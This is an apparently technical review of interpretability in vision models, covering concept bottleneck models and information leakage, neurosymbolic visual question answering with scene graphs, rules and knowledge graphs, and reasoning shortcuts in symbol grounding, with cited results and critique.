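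Some of a CEM's extra accuracy comes from information that is not in its concept scores. A CEM trained on the shared labels identified 76.9% of the birds, but a linear classifier given only its concept scores identified 69.7%. With the original labels, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. A classifier given the CEM's internal vectors reached 68.6%, so the missing information was in the vectors. An ordinary CBM had a smaller gap with the shared labels (72.6% against 69.0%), so most of its information about the species is in the scores.

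To find out how that information gets there, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each feature could cover. A ResNet's features cover most or all of the image, while a BagNet's features each cover one small square. The encoders learned only to predict the shared concept labels, and a linear classifier then predicted the species from the resulting scores.

| Image encoder | Area per feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
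|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The fall from 72% to 43% suggests that much of the species information in ordinary concept scores comes from outside any one small patch. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that the encoders may also differ in other ways, so patch size may not explain the whole fall. Training BagNet-33 on concepts and species together raised species accuracy to 55.0% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%, as we would expect if joint training encourages leakage.

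BagNet-33's scores contain about as much information about the species as the true concept labels do, but not necessarily the same information. Each score comes from a single patch, so the researchers could check whether that patch was close to the right part of the bird. With the shared labels, it was close for 80% of the head concepts they checked but only 18% of the body concepts. The model was often using the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. The shared labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so anything that identifies the species also predicts all its concepts, and the head identifies species well. With the original labels, the patch was close for 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts, but only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts.

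Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part that each concept refers to. In the BagNet-33 model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755; for other parts, the drop was only 0.135. The CEM's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.034, just 0.017 more than when the researchers blurred a random area. Yet blurring the part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and the concept scores alone would have given a person almost no sign of why.

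Saralajew and colleagues conclude that local features let researchers measure whether a score is based on the right evidence, but don't guarantee that it is. They did not test corrections, but if a tail score depends on the head, a person who corrects the score after looking at the tail changes what the label predictor uses as evidence about the head.

### Concepts supplied by a vision-language model

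Hiring people to label concepts is expensive, so many newer CBMs get the labels from a vision-language model. Typically, a language model such as GPT-3 lists concepts for each class, and CLIP measures how similar each photograph is to each concept's text. The CBM uses these similarities as its concept scores, or as labels for training a concept encoder.

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modality Image Interpretation via Concept Decomposition Vector of Visual-Language Models*, point out problems with both steps. A language model's list for the blue grosbeak left out its blue wings and included descriptions that were false, irrelevant or not visual. The modality gap can also distort the similarities. Their model learns concepts from images first, then finds words for them. Participants in a user study ranked its descriptions as matching the images better than those of other CLIP-based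 CBMs, but they couldn't see whether the classifier relied on what the descriptions mention.

CLIP is also bad at telling whether a concept is present. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared CLIP's scores for images with and without a concept, using photographs of birds, monuments and everyday objects. CLIP often gave higher scores to the images that lacked the concept, and the reported failure rates of 40–50% are close to the 50% expected from random scores.

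Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested what a CBM learns from such labels. They used artificial pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, so they knew every true concept. They took labels from CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from their names. For comparison, they used the true labels with 25% random errors.

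The researchers used two classifiers to predict which of 36 objects each picture showed. One learned from the CBM's concept scores. The other applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into objects, so it works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
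| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier was almost perfect in every case because it could adapt to whatever the scores contained. With Grounding DINO's labels, the correct rule was barely more accurate than guessing, which gives 3%. Grounding DINO's concept accuracy of 85% probably looks good because most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a model that nearly always predicts absence is usually right. Reasoning shortcuts create the same problem for systems with rules, since wrong concepts can still lead to right answers.

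Random errors did little harm because they averaged out during training. The vision-language models' errors depend on what is in the picture, so the encoder learns them too. For example, a model may report a boat wherever there is water. Schmalwasser and colleagues used plain shapes on white backgrounds, which are unlike the photographs these models learned from, so the errors may be smaller on ordinary images.

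### Would random words do as well?

If named concepts help a classifier because of their meaning, random words should help less. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this on CLIP, without a bottleneck, in *Waffling around for Performance*. An earlier method had improved CLIP's accuracy by adding GPT-3 descriptions to the class name, as in "waffle, which has a round shape", and averaging the image's similarity to several such texts. Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words and character strings.

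| Text compared with the image | Average accuracy on eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Class name | 57.34% |
| Class name and GPT-3 descriptions | 58.56% |
| Class name and random text | 58.57% |
| Class name and broad category, such as "food" | 58.96% |

With one CLIP model, random text gave the same improvement as the descriptions. With two others, the descriptions were ahead by 0.2 and 0.6 points. Roth and colleagues think the gain comes mainly from averaging over many versions of the text. Accuracy dropped when they used only the best-matching description for each class, which supports this explanation. The meaning of the broad categories did help, because it clears up ambiguous names such as "boxer", which refers to a dog in a set of animals.

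The class name remained in every text, so this experiment shows only that the descriptions added little to it. A CBM has to classify images from the concepts alone. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) still got over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of 100 kinds of object, using random strings or terms from Roman law as concepts.

Their explanation is that many CBMs built on vision-language models use only weighted sums. If $z$ is the image vector, $W_c$ turns it into concept scores and $W_f$ turns the scores into a label, then

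$$W_f(W_c z)=(W_fW_c)z=Wz$$

which is an ordinary linear classifier. Suppose an image vector has two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the concepts "jurisprudence" and "record" happen to get the scores $a+b$ and $a-b$. Half the sum of the scores is $a$ and half the difference is $b$, so the label predictor can recover both numbers, whatever the concepts' names are. Given enough concepts, it can recover almost everything in the vector. Schmalwasser and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, where named concepts did only slightly better than an equal number of random directions.

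Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinear step inside the concept encoder to stop the two layers from merging into one. With this change, the choice of concepts affected accuracy on ImageNet100, which was 85.5% with relevant concepts and about 25 points lower with random words. But getting about 60% right among 100 classes with random words means the model still uses a lot of information that the words don't describe. Their claim that the nonlinear step makes predictions genuinely depend on the concepts is therefore too strong.

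They also propose a way to check a list of concepts before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores, convert the scores into shares that add up to 1, and calculate the entropy. It is 4.61 if all the shares are equal and lower if a few concepts stand out. On ImageNet100, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law terms and 4.57 for random strings. On CUB, it was 4.31 for the real bird attributes and 4.49 for Roman law terms, so the vision-language model's scores for bird attributes were only slightly more selective than its scores for legal terms.

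These results mean that a CBM's accuracy is no evidence that its scores match their names, though some scores may still match. Any claim that they match needs a comparison with random words or, better, with true concept labels.

### Is some leakage acceptable?

Preventing leakage leads to avoidable mistakes if the list of concepts is incomplete, because the model can then use only the listed concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the list is normally incomplete, since nobody can list and label everything that might matter for a task.

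The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra information $R$ must contain everything about the label $Y$ that the image $X$ reveals and the concepts $C$ leave out:

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

The information about each concept must also stay in the component that a person changes when correcting that concept. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the label error after setting every concept to its true value. The label predictor then has to use the true values well, and the extra information only has to supply what is missing.

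The main test used just 22 of CUB's concepts. A CBM with separately trained parts identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid CBM with 500 additional unnamed values and the new loss identified 73.3%, and correcting its concepts raised its accuracy further. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well and, on average, shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts for each species. Two copies of the ordinary CBM with different random starting weights shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the new loss shared only 2.0 with the ordinary CBM.

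Espinosa Zarlenga therefore sees no clear sense in which the leaky model is less interpretable. But the top five weights don't show how much the concepts contribute in total, because 500 small contributions can add up to more than five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga also points out that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. That is true if the explanation has to cover everything that makes a bird a sparrow, but a CBM without leakage can still show everything its label predictor used, and the hybrid can't. Which model is better depends on whether the user needs the hybrid's higher accuracy more than the CBM's fuller explanation.

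The argument for benign leakage also relies on results after correcting many or all of the concepts. In practice, people will probably correct only a few, and this can make a prediction worse even without leakage. Suppose "striped chest" and "spotted chest" each add 3 to a species' total, which starts at −1.5. A bird of that species has spots, but the model mistakes them for stripes. The total is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82, so the model still identifies the species correctly. If a person only removes the stripes, the total falls to −1.5 and the probability to 0.18. The probability returns to 0.82 only when the person also adds the spots.

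Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, study how often such corrections do harm in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026). They first prove that the two conditions for benign leakage don't rule out harm. Even when the first condition holds almost exactly and the second holds exactly, correcting a concept can increase the average error by an arbitrarily large amount. This is because the conditions concern what the representation contains, while harm also depends on how the label predictor responds when one part of the representation changes and the rest stays the same.

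To test how common such cases are, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid CBMs on 80 sets of 50 CUB concepts. They corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders and recorded the average loss after each step. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the orders, the loss rose above its starting value at some point. Corrections tended to do more harm when the set of concepts left out more of the relevant information.

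Their remedy is a second loss that penalises any single correction that increases the label error:

$$L_{\text{mono}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ \ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S\right)\right]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the label error after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $\ell_{S\cup\{i\}}$ is the error after also correcting concept $i$. Adding this loss reduced the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4% and cut the largest increase in loss during correction from an average of 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

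Even the larger of these increases is small, and an order counts as harmful if it causes any increase, so the percentages measure how common harm is, not how serious it is. Some of the harm may also come from errors in the labels. Verghese and colleagues took the true values from CUB's original annotations, where each photograph had only one annotator, so some of their "corrections" will have replaced a right score with a wrong one.

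## Can rules and stored knowledge be attached to a vision-language model?

A concept bottleneck model can detect "red" and "cube", but it can't represent that one object is to the left of another. It uses learned weights to turn its concept scores into a label. A neurosymbolic system instead describes the picture with symbols that include relations, then runs a written program on them. If the program accepts only true-or-false facts, it can't exploit small differences between scores the way a leaky concept bottleneck model does.

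### From a picture and a question to an answer

The usual description is a scene graph, in which the nodes are objects and the arrows between them are relations. Sarkar, Yu and Idris (2025), in *Reasoning in Computer Vision*, define it as

$$G=(V,E),\qquad E\subseteq V\times R\times V$$

where $V$ is the set of objects and $R$ is the set of possible relations. Each element of $E$ is a statement such as (cube, left of, sphere). With colours and shapes added, the cube scene becomes a short list of facts:

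```
object(o1).   shape(o1, cube).     colour(o1, red).
object(o2).   shape(o2, sphere).   colour(o2, blue).
left_of(o1, o2).
```

Another part of the system translates the question into a program. The table shows a program for "What colour is the object to the right of the cube?" The last column shows what happens if the vision model mistakes the sphere's blue for green.

| Step | Meaning | Result | Result with the wrong colour |
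|---|---|---|---|
| scene | Take all objects | o1, o2 | o1, o2 |
| filter_shape[cube] | Keep the cubes | o1 | o1 |
| unique | Take the only one left | o1 | o1 |
| relate_right | Find what is to its right | o2 | o2 |
| unique | Take the only one left | o2 | o2 |
| query_color | Read its colour | blue | green |

The fourth step relies on the rule that if A is to the left of B, then B is to the right of A.

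Someone who gets the wrong answer "green" can trace the program's steps. The program picked the right object, so the mistake must be in the stored colour. Changing that colour to blue and rerunning the program gives the right answer. But the trace covers only the facts used to answer the question, so it wouldn't show whether the vision model had also got the cube's colour wrong.

*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) describes a program that answered "yes" because its object locator had drawn a box around a fruit that wasn't there. After further training, the locator drew no box and the answer changed to "no".

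### An early system and its weak point

In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) built a system of this kind for CLEVR, a set of artificial pictures of coloured shapes with computer-generated questions. One part finds the objects and their properties, another turns the question into a program, and ordinary Python functions run the program. The question parser needed only 270 example programs, after which it learned from whether the system's answers were right.

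The system answered 99.8% of the questions in CLEVR correctly. But MAC, a neural network that used no example programs, reached 98.9%, so accuracy on CLEVR is weak evidence that symbols help.

A harder version of CLEVR is more informative. In the training pictures, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the test pictures, the two shapes swap colours. The accuracy of Yi and colleagues' system fell to 63.9%, while the other four systems compared scored 68.7–78.8%. The researchers traced the problem to the part that recognises properties, which had learned to infer an object's shape from its colour. Adding a network that judges shape from greyscale pictures raised accuracy to 98.4%, with no change to the question parser or the program.

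This is a good example of why separate parts are useful, since the researchers could find the fault and repair it in isolation. But the program did nothing to prevent the fault, and applied the right steps to the wrong shapes.

The system did much worse on questions that people had written about CLEVR pictures. With 18,000 example programs it scored 67.0%, about the same as an earlier system that runs its programs with learned networks (66.6%). The trace also doesn't explain every answer, because the system picks an answer at random when one step's output is the wrong type of input for the next.

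### Letting a language model write the rules

Yi and colleagues wrote their Python functions by hand, so a new kind of question may need new code. Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026), in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, had language models write the missing rules. They used answer-set programming, in which a rule of the form "a :- b, c" means that a is true whenever b and c are true. This rule, adapted from their CLEVR program, selects red objects:

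```
state(T+1,ID) :- filter_red(T), state(T,ID), has_color(ID,red).
```

If step T of the question asks for red objects, and object ID is red and still a candidate, it remains a candidate at the next step. A rule with nothing before the ":-" forbids a situation. One such rule forbids two candidates at a "unique" step. If the vision model misclassifies the sphere as a second cube, a question about "the cube" gets no answer, so the error is at least visible.

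The researchers started with complete, handwritten programs for three datasets: CLEVR, GQA and CLEGR-V, which contains pictures of transit maps. They deleted every rule that mentioned one operation and asked a language model to replace them, using at most ten examples. A solver ran each suggestion. If a suggestion failed, the language model received the error message or the wrong answer and tried again. New rules also had to give the right answers on earlier examples. The table shows the average accuracy over the operations tested.

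| Dataset | Rules in the full program | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 60 | 99.2% | 99.9% | 88.5% |
| CLEVR | 72 | 99.4% | 100% | 94.1% |
| CLEGR-V | 56 | 97.3% | 98.5% | 86.8% |

The averages make weak models look better than they are. Llama produced no usable rules for most CLEGR-V operations, and in those cases the average includes the incomplete program's score. That score is high if few questions need the missing operation.

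Good language models can write rules that the program lacks. Deleting the rules for "select", which almost every GQA question uses, reduced accuracy to 9.6%. Rules written by GPT-4o and Gemini restored it to 100%, but Llama's only raised it to 32.2%. GPT-4o also wrote rules for operations missing from the original program, such as checking whether one object is between two others, with about 97% accuracy.

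In every test, the program received a correct scene graph and a correctly translated question, so these figures don't measure how well the system recognizes what is in an image. With such input, the complete program always answers correctly. In the GQA system that these rules come from, the models CLIP and OWL-ViT supply the facts, and CLIP is often wrong about whether a concept is present. An earlier version of the work, *Declarative Knowledge Distillation from Large Language Models for Visual Question Answering Datasets* (2024), used the program that GQA provides with each question, so it didn't test translation either. Eiter and colleagues also don't compare their system with a vision-language model that answers directly.

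### Drawing the symbols from images

A language model given only a class name may suggest symbols that can't be seen in an image. For basophils, a type of blood cell, one such method produced "presence of allergic response". *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by starting from training images. A vision-language model lists what it detects in images of each class. GPT-4o-mini uses these lists to suggest symbols, then combines up to three symbols into a rule, such as "rows of crops and green areas mean farmland".

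For a new image $x$, a vision-language model estimates the probability $p(s\mid x)$ that each symbol $s$ is present. A rule is only as strong as its weakest symbol, and a class gets the score of its best rule:

$$F_2(y)=\max_{l\in L_y}\ \min_{s\in l}\ p(s\mid x),\qquad F(y)=(1-\lambda)\,F_1(y)+\lambda\,F_2(y)$$

Here $L_y$ is the set of rules for class $y$, and $F_1$ is the probability that the vision-language model gives the class when prompted directly. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the rules count. Sinha and colleagues chose values of 0.5 or 0.7 using validation images.

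The table gives the results with LLaVA-1.6 as the vision-language model. Symbol-LLM is the earlier method that works from class names alone.

| Dataset | Model alone | With Symbol-LLM | With Concept-RuleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 10.1% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| DermaMNIST (skin conditions) | 36.7% | 38.2% | 48.7% |
| UC Merced (satellite images) | 38.7% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| WHU (satellite images) | 27.3% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
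| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 61.3% | 61.3% | 63.5% |

The rules improved on the model alone in all five datasets, but the model's scores without them were low. On BloodMNIST, which has eight classes, the model alone scored below the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

Two ablations used UC Merced and an older model, InstructBLIP. In the first, accuracy was 48.0% when the language model received no information from the images and 57.3% when it received it at every stage, so the images lead to better rules. In the second, Sinha and colleagues varied the weight of the rules, $\lambda$. Accuracy was 41.3% without rules, 49.3% at $\lambda=0.3$, 57.3% at 0.7 and 48.0% at 0.9, so the rules and the direct answer work better together than when either dominates.

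But that improvement may not depend on the logic. Roth and colleagues found that random text helped CLIP almost as much as real descriptions, probably because averaging over several texts improves accuracy. Here too, the rules add many questions about the same image. Giving each class another class's rules would show how much the rules' content matters, but the main experiments don't include this test.

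Using a medical model, LLaVA-Med, to check the symbols lowered accuracy in five of six cases with the three general-purpose models, although better perception should make the rules more useful. Accuracy rose only for LLaVA-1.6 on DermaMNIST, from 48.7% to 66.3%. These results contradict Sinha and colleagues' claim that the check improves accuracy on both medical datasets.

### Asking a foundation model for the symbols

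*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) combines a program written by people with a large pretrained model that fills in the program's symbols without any training for the task. For CLEVR, the model lists the objects and their properties. For a leaf, it describes the edge, shape and texture, and a decision tree uses these to identify the species.

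They compared this with Scallop and ISED, which train small networks by checking whether the program's final answers are right. The table shows the best result of each kind.

| Task | Best trained system | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 86.0% |
| Evaluating handwritten arithmetic | 96.6% | 71.0% |
| Identifying leaves | 82.3% | 50.9% |
| CLEVR questions | 75.0% | 90.0% |
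| Family relationships described in text | 40.0% | 79.0% |

Prompted models scored lower than the trained systems on three of the four image tasks, but they improve quickly with size. On CLEVR, Qwen2.5-VL scored 25% with 3 billion parameters and 90% with 72 billion. Slight image noise lowered accuracy on handwritten arithmetic by 6 points for prompted models and 21 for the trained systems. Some of the trained systems' lead comes from wrong symbols that happen to produce right answers.

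The symbols made errors easy to locate. In one CLEVR example, the system answered "rubber" instead of "metal", and its list of objects showed that Gemini had mislabeled the material of a green cylinder.

Unlike the other two approaches, this one doesn't use a language model to write the rules. Stein and colleagues regard choosing the symbols and writing the program as the main unsolved problem. When they asked ChatGPT to write code for a CLEVR question, it produced the wrong program.

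### Does a program beat answering directly?

Stein and colleagues also had the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answer CLEVR questions directly, reasoning step by step in words. Its accuracy was lower than with the program and less stable as the questions became more complex. Using one model for both is a fair way to isolate the program's effect, but people supplied the program, so the direct version also had to work out which steps to take.

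Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap in *Visual Set Program Synthesizer*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to write short programs for questions such as which soda on a shelf has the least sugar. An object detector and a text reader supply the facts, and a lookup table provides details that aren't visible, such as calories. The system correctly answered 93.8% of the questions in their own benchmark. The 72-billion-parameter version, answering directly, got 38.6%, or 42.1% when its prompt included the same lookup table.

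Cheng and colleagues conclude that direct models have the information they need but lack a mechanism for this kind of logic. The comparison can't show that, because only their program writer was trained on the benchmark's 80,000 training examples. ViperGPT and VisProg, which also write programs, had no such training. With the lookup table, ViperGPT scored 40.8%, slightly below the large model answering directly, and VisProg scored 31.4%. Training therefore seems to matter at least as much as using a program. The right comparison would be a 7-billion-parameter model trained to answer the same questions directly. The baseline figures also need some caution, because the paper reports scores for a 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 that it calls "hypothetical".

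Replacing the detector's output with the true objects raised accuracy only from 93.8% to 95.1%. Most of the errors were therefore in the programs, although the paper's conclusion attributes them to perception.

Both studies use models from early 2025, and newer ones may well need a program less.

### Joining a knowledge graph to the model

Some questions depend on facts that aren't in the picture. A knowledge graph stores such facts as triples, for example (traffic light, used for, controlling traffic). The most direct way to use them is to write the scene and the stored knowledge in the same logical language, as *Scalable Neural-Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2023) does. This simplified version of one of its rules finds the objects in a picture that control traffic:

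```
target(O) :- name(O,N), used_for(N,controlling_traffic).
```

The vision model names object O, the knowledge graph gives the uses of things with that name, and the rule connects the two. If the vision model calls the traffic light a street lamp, the program never retrieves the stored fact about traffic lights, even though that fact is correct.

Most systems that attach a knowledge graph to a vision-language model connect the two more loosely. Davis, Sadiq and colleagues (2025) reviewed these systems in *Augmented Vision-Language Models* and sorted them by when they add outside information.

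Early fusion adds stored knowledge to the input. The simplest method finds relevant triples in a knowledge graph and writes them into the prompt as text. Other methods turn part of the graph into vectors that the model can attend to, or merge it with a scene graph. In middle fusion, the model's internal activity triggers a search of the graph, and the result feeds back into later computation. Late fusion uses the model's first output to trigger outside processing or checks.

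The review found that early fusion mostly means retrieving stored facts. Running a symbolic computation before the model begins is rare, and Davis and colleagues identify one main example, from 2019. So "adding a knowledge graph" often means adding more text to an opaque model's input. People can read the graph's triples, but can't tell from them whether the model used that information.

A model's accuracy can depend on how it receives the facts as well as on the facts themselves. *ViSR-KGC* (2026) gives a vision-language model part of a knowledge graph drawn as an image and asks it to fill in missing facts. Changing only the layout of the drawing lowered accuracy, whereas a program that runs on the graph's triples would give the same result for any layout.

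### What the stored knowledge contributes

The best way to test whether knowledge helps is to remove it or change its quality. *A Knowledge Noise Mitigation Framework for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering* (2025) did this on OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No outside knowledge | 61.3% |
| Knowledge found with long queries | 60.4% |
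| Knowledge found with more precise queries | 61.5% |
| The same, with irrelevant passages filtered out | 62.4% |
| The same, used only when the model needs it | 63.2% |

Plain retrieval did slightly worse than no retrieval, and all the improvements together added only 1.9 points to the model's own score. *Boosting Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering with Structured Context Reasoning* (2026) reports a similarly small effect on the same dataset, where adding knowledge passages to notes about the image raised accuracy from 47.5% to 49.0%. Organising the information better raised it to 52.1%.

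The gains are small partly because the system has to identify what is in the picture before it can look anything up. In an example from *Fine-Grained Knowledge Structuring and Retrieval for Visual Question Answering* (2025), a system that describes a photograph of the Karnin Lift Bridge only as a "bridge" is unlikely to find the right facts. Some versions of the paper's method with parts removed did worse than GPT-4o without retrieval, partly because wrong facts misled the model.

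*Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) found that telling models the correct name of the thing in a picture barely helped them answer questions that depend on what it looks like outside that picture. Removing the image search tool made performance on these questions much worse, and a graph of text triples can't easily replace that tool.

Knowledge graphs seem more useful for keeping track of a scene over time. *Spatiotemporal Knowledge Graphs as Persistent Scene Memory for Embodied Question Answering* (2025) uses one to find the video frames relevant to a question. The right frame ranked first 6.7 percentage points more often with the graph than with the same image encoder alone. The comparison is well matched, but it measures frame retrieval, not question answering.

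These experiments remove knowledge, filter it or add it in stages. Swapping the facts between entities would be a stricter test. If accuracy stayed the same, the model would either not be using the facts or be benefiting only from a longer prompt.

### What the trace leaves unexplained

When a program alone produces the answer, the explanation passes the intervention test by design. If the cube's colour is changed from red to blue in the list of facts, the program will report that the cube is blue, and its answers about the sphere won't change. None of the methods for editing a model's internal features is that reliable. But the trace starts from the facts, so it can't show why the vision model detected a cube. It also explains only the combined system, and the same vision-language model may reach its answer differently when it answers a question directly.

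A program is also limited to the properties and operations that someone has provided. Yi and colleagues' system has no symbol for a scratch on the cube, so no rule can refer to one. *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026) describes the same limitation in early systems that wrote Python code, which could call only a fixed library of vision tools. Newer systems write their own tools for each question, but then someone has to check that the new code is right.

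Concept-RuleNet has a more basic problem, because its final prediction mixes the rules with the model's direct answer. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and two blood cell types have these invented scores.

| | Rules | Direct answer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basophil | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Eosinophil | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The basophil scores higher under the rules, but the system predicts an eosinophil. It can still display the best eosinophil rule as its explanation, even though the direct answer decided the result. The rule's score isn't fully transparent either, since each symbol's probability comes from a vision-language model's yes-or-no answer. Showing the rules' scores for both classes next to the direct answer would at least let readers see when that answer had overridden the rules.

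## Do learned symbols mean what the rules assume?

A rule about pedestrians only works as intended if the symbol "pedestrian" refers to pedestrians. Labelling every concept in every training image is expensive, so researchers often train neurosymbolic systems only on the final answers. The network can then learn the wrong concepts while the rules still produce the right answers from them. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) call this a reasoning shortcut in their introduction to the subject, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

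### Twenty-seven ways to obey one rule

Their main example is a car that has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Let $g$ be the true concepts in an image, $\alpha$ the map from true concepts to the ones the network reports, and $\beta$ the rule that turns concepts into an action. A reasoning shortcut is a map that changes at least one concept but leaves every action correct:

$$\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data},\qquad \alpha\neq\text{identity}$$

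Two yes-or-no concepts give four situations.

| What is there | Correct action | Reports that lead to this action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, both |
| Red light only | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, both |
| Both | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, both |

There are $4^4$, or 256, ways to map the four situations to reports, and $1\times3\times3\times3=27$ of them get every action right. One of these is the intended map and the other 26 are shortcuts. More training images can't rule out the shortcuts, because the table already covers every possible situation. In general, a label that fits $M$ combinations of concepts multiplies the number of maps that get every action right by $M^M$.

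One of the 26 shortcuts reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light, and never reports a pedestrian. The car still stops for pedestrians, but it gives a red light as the reason. Marconato and colleagues then imagine reusing these concepts in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would drive at the pedestrian. Of the 27 maps, 15 make it drive on in at least one situation with a pedestrian, 8 only make it stop needlessly at a red light, and 4 always give the right action. (These figures count the possible maps. They don't say how likely a network is to learn each one.)

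Training on both rules from the start would remove most of the shortcuts. Suppose a siren signals each emergency to the system. A red light alone is then the only situation that means "stop" normally and "go" in an emergency, so the network has to report it correctly. Only the two situations with a pedestrian remain interchangeable, which leaves $2\times2=4$ maps. All four detect pedestrians correctly and can be wrong only about whether there is also a red light.

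A new rule has to separate situations that the old one treats alike, so adding "stop if there is both a pedestrian and a red light" would remove none of the 27 maps. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) likewise found in experiments that extra knowledge helped only if it resolved an ambiguity left by the labels. One-way rules are even weaker, because a network can satisfy "if there is a pedestrian, stop" by never detecting one. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes this kind of trivial solution from learning a different meaning.

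### When do the labels determine the concepts?

Marconato and colleagues set out conditions under which correct labels guarantee correct concepts. Each image must determine its true concepts, and those concepts must determine a single label through the rules. The system must also gain no confidence by spreading probability over combinations of concepts that lead to different labels. Finally, the intended map from true concepts to learned ones must be the only map that gets every label right. Under these conditions, any system that fits the labels perfectly has learned the intended concepts.

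This last condition depends on the training data as well as the rules. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from sums, and the data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading, because the sums then determine 5, followed by 4 and 3, and finally 2.

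The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. Marconato and colleagues also describe a result for imperfect systems that use the same network to read each object separately. If the rules give a different label for each pair of identical concepts, as addition does, concept errors shrink as label errors shrink. But for two digits, the bound on concept errors falls only with the square root of the label errors, so the digit errors can be much larger than the sum errors when the sum errors are small.

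A set of rules can be checked for shortcuts before training, but no known method can always confirm quickly that none exist. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) proved that deciding whether rules are free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, although a shortcut is easy to verify once found. The result covers one-to-one maps between network outputs and concepts, and assumes that the intended map is known.

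Simple checks can miss shortcuts. Suppose the only rules are that green follows red, amber follows green and red follows amber. Swapping any two names breaks a rule, so a test that tries every swap finds no shortcut. Yet calling red "green", green "amber" and amber "red" obeys all three rules.

In practice, Takemura and colleagues' program searched each of eight benchmark tasks in about half a second or less, though it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts. A driving task with 21 outputs reached that limit. Their repair procedure, which fixes the meaning of one output at a time, had to fix all 21 before only the intended map remained, so the rules did not help settle what the outputs meant. This result may be too pessimistic, because the test used a handful of artificial examples and the full training data might exclude more maps. They also report that the procedure failed on a second driving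 task, which is odd because fixing every output should always leave just one map.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) measured how often trained systems learn the intended concepts. In its first task, MNIST-EvenOdd, each example is a pair of handwritten digits labelled with their sum, and only some pairs occur. If 0 always came with 6 and 2 with 8, for instance, a network could read the pairs as 3 + 3 and 5 + 5 and still get the sums right.

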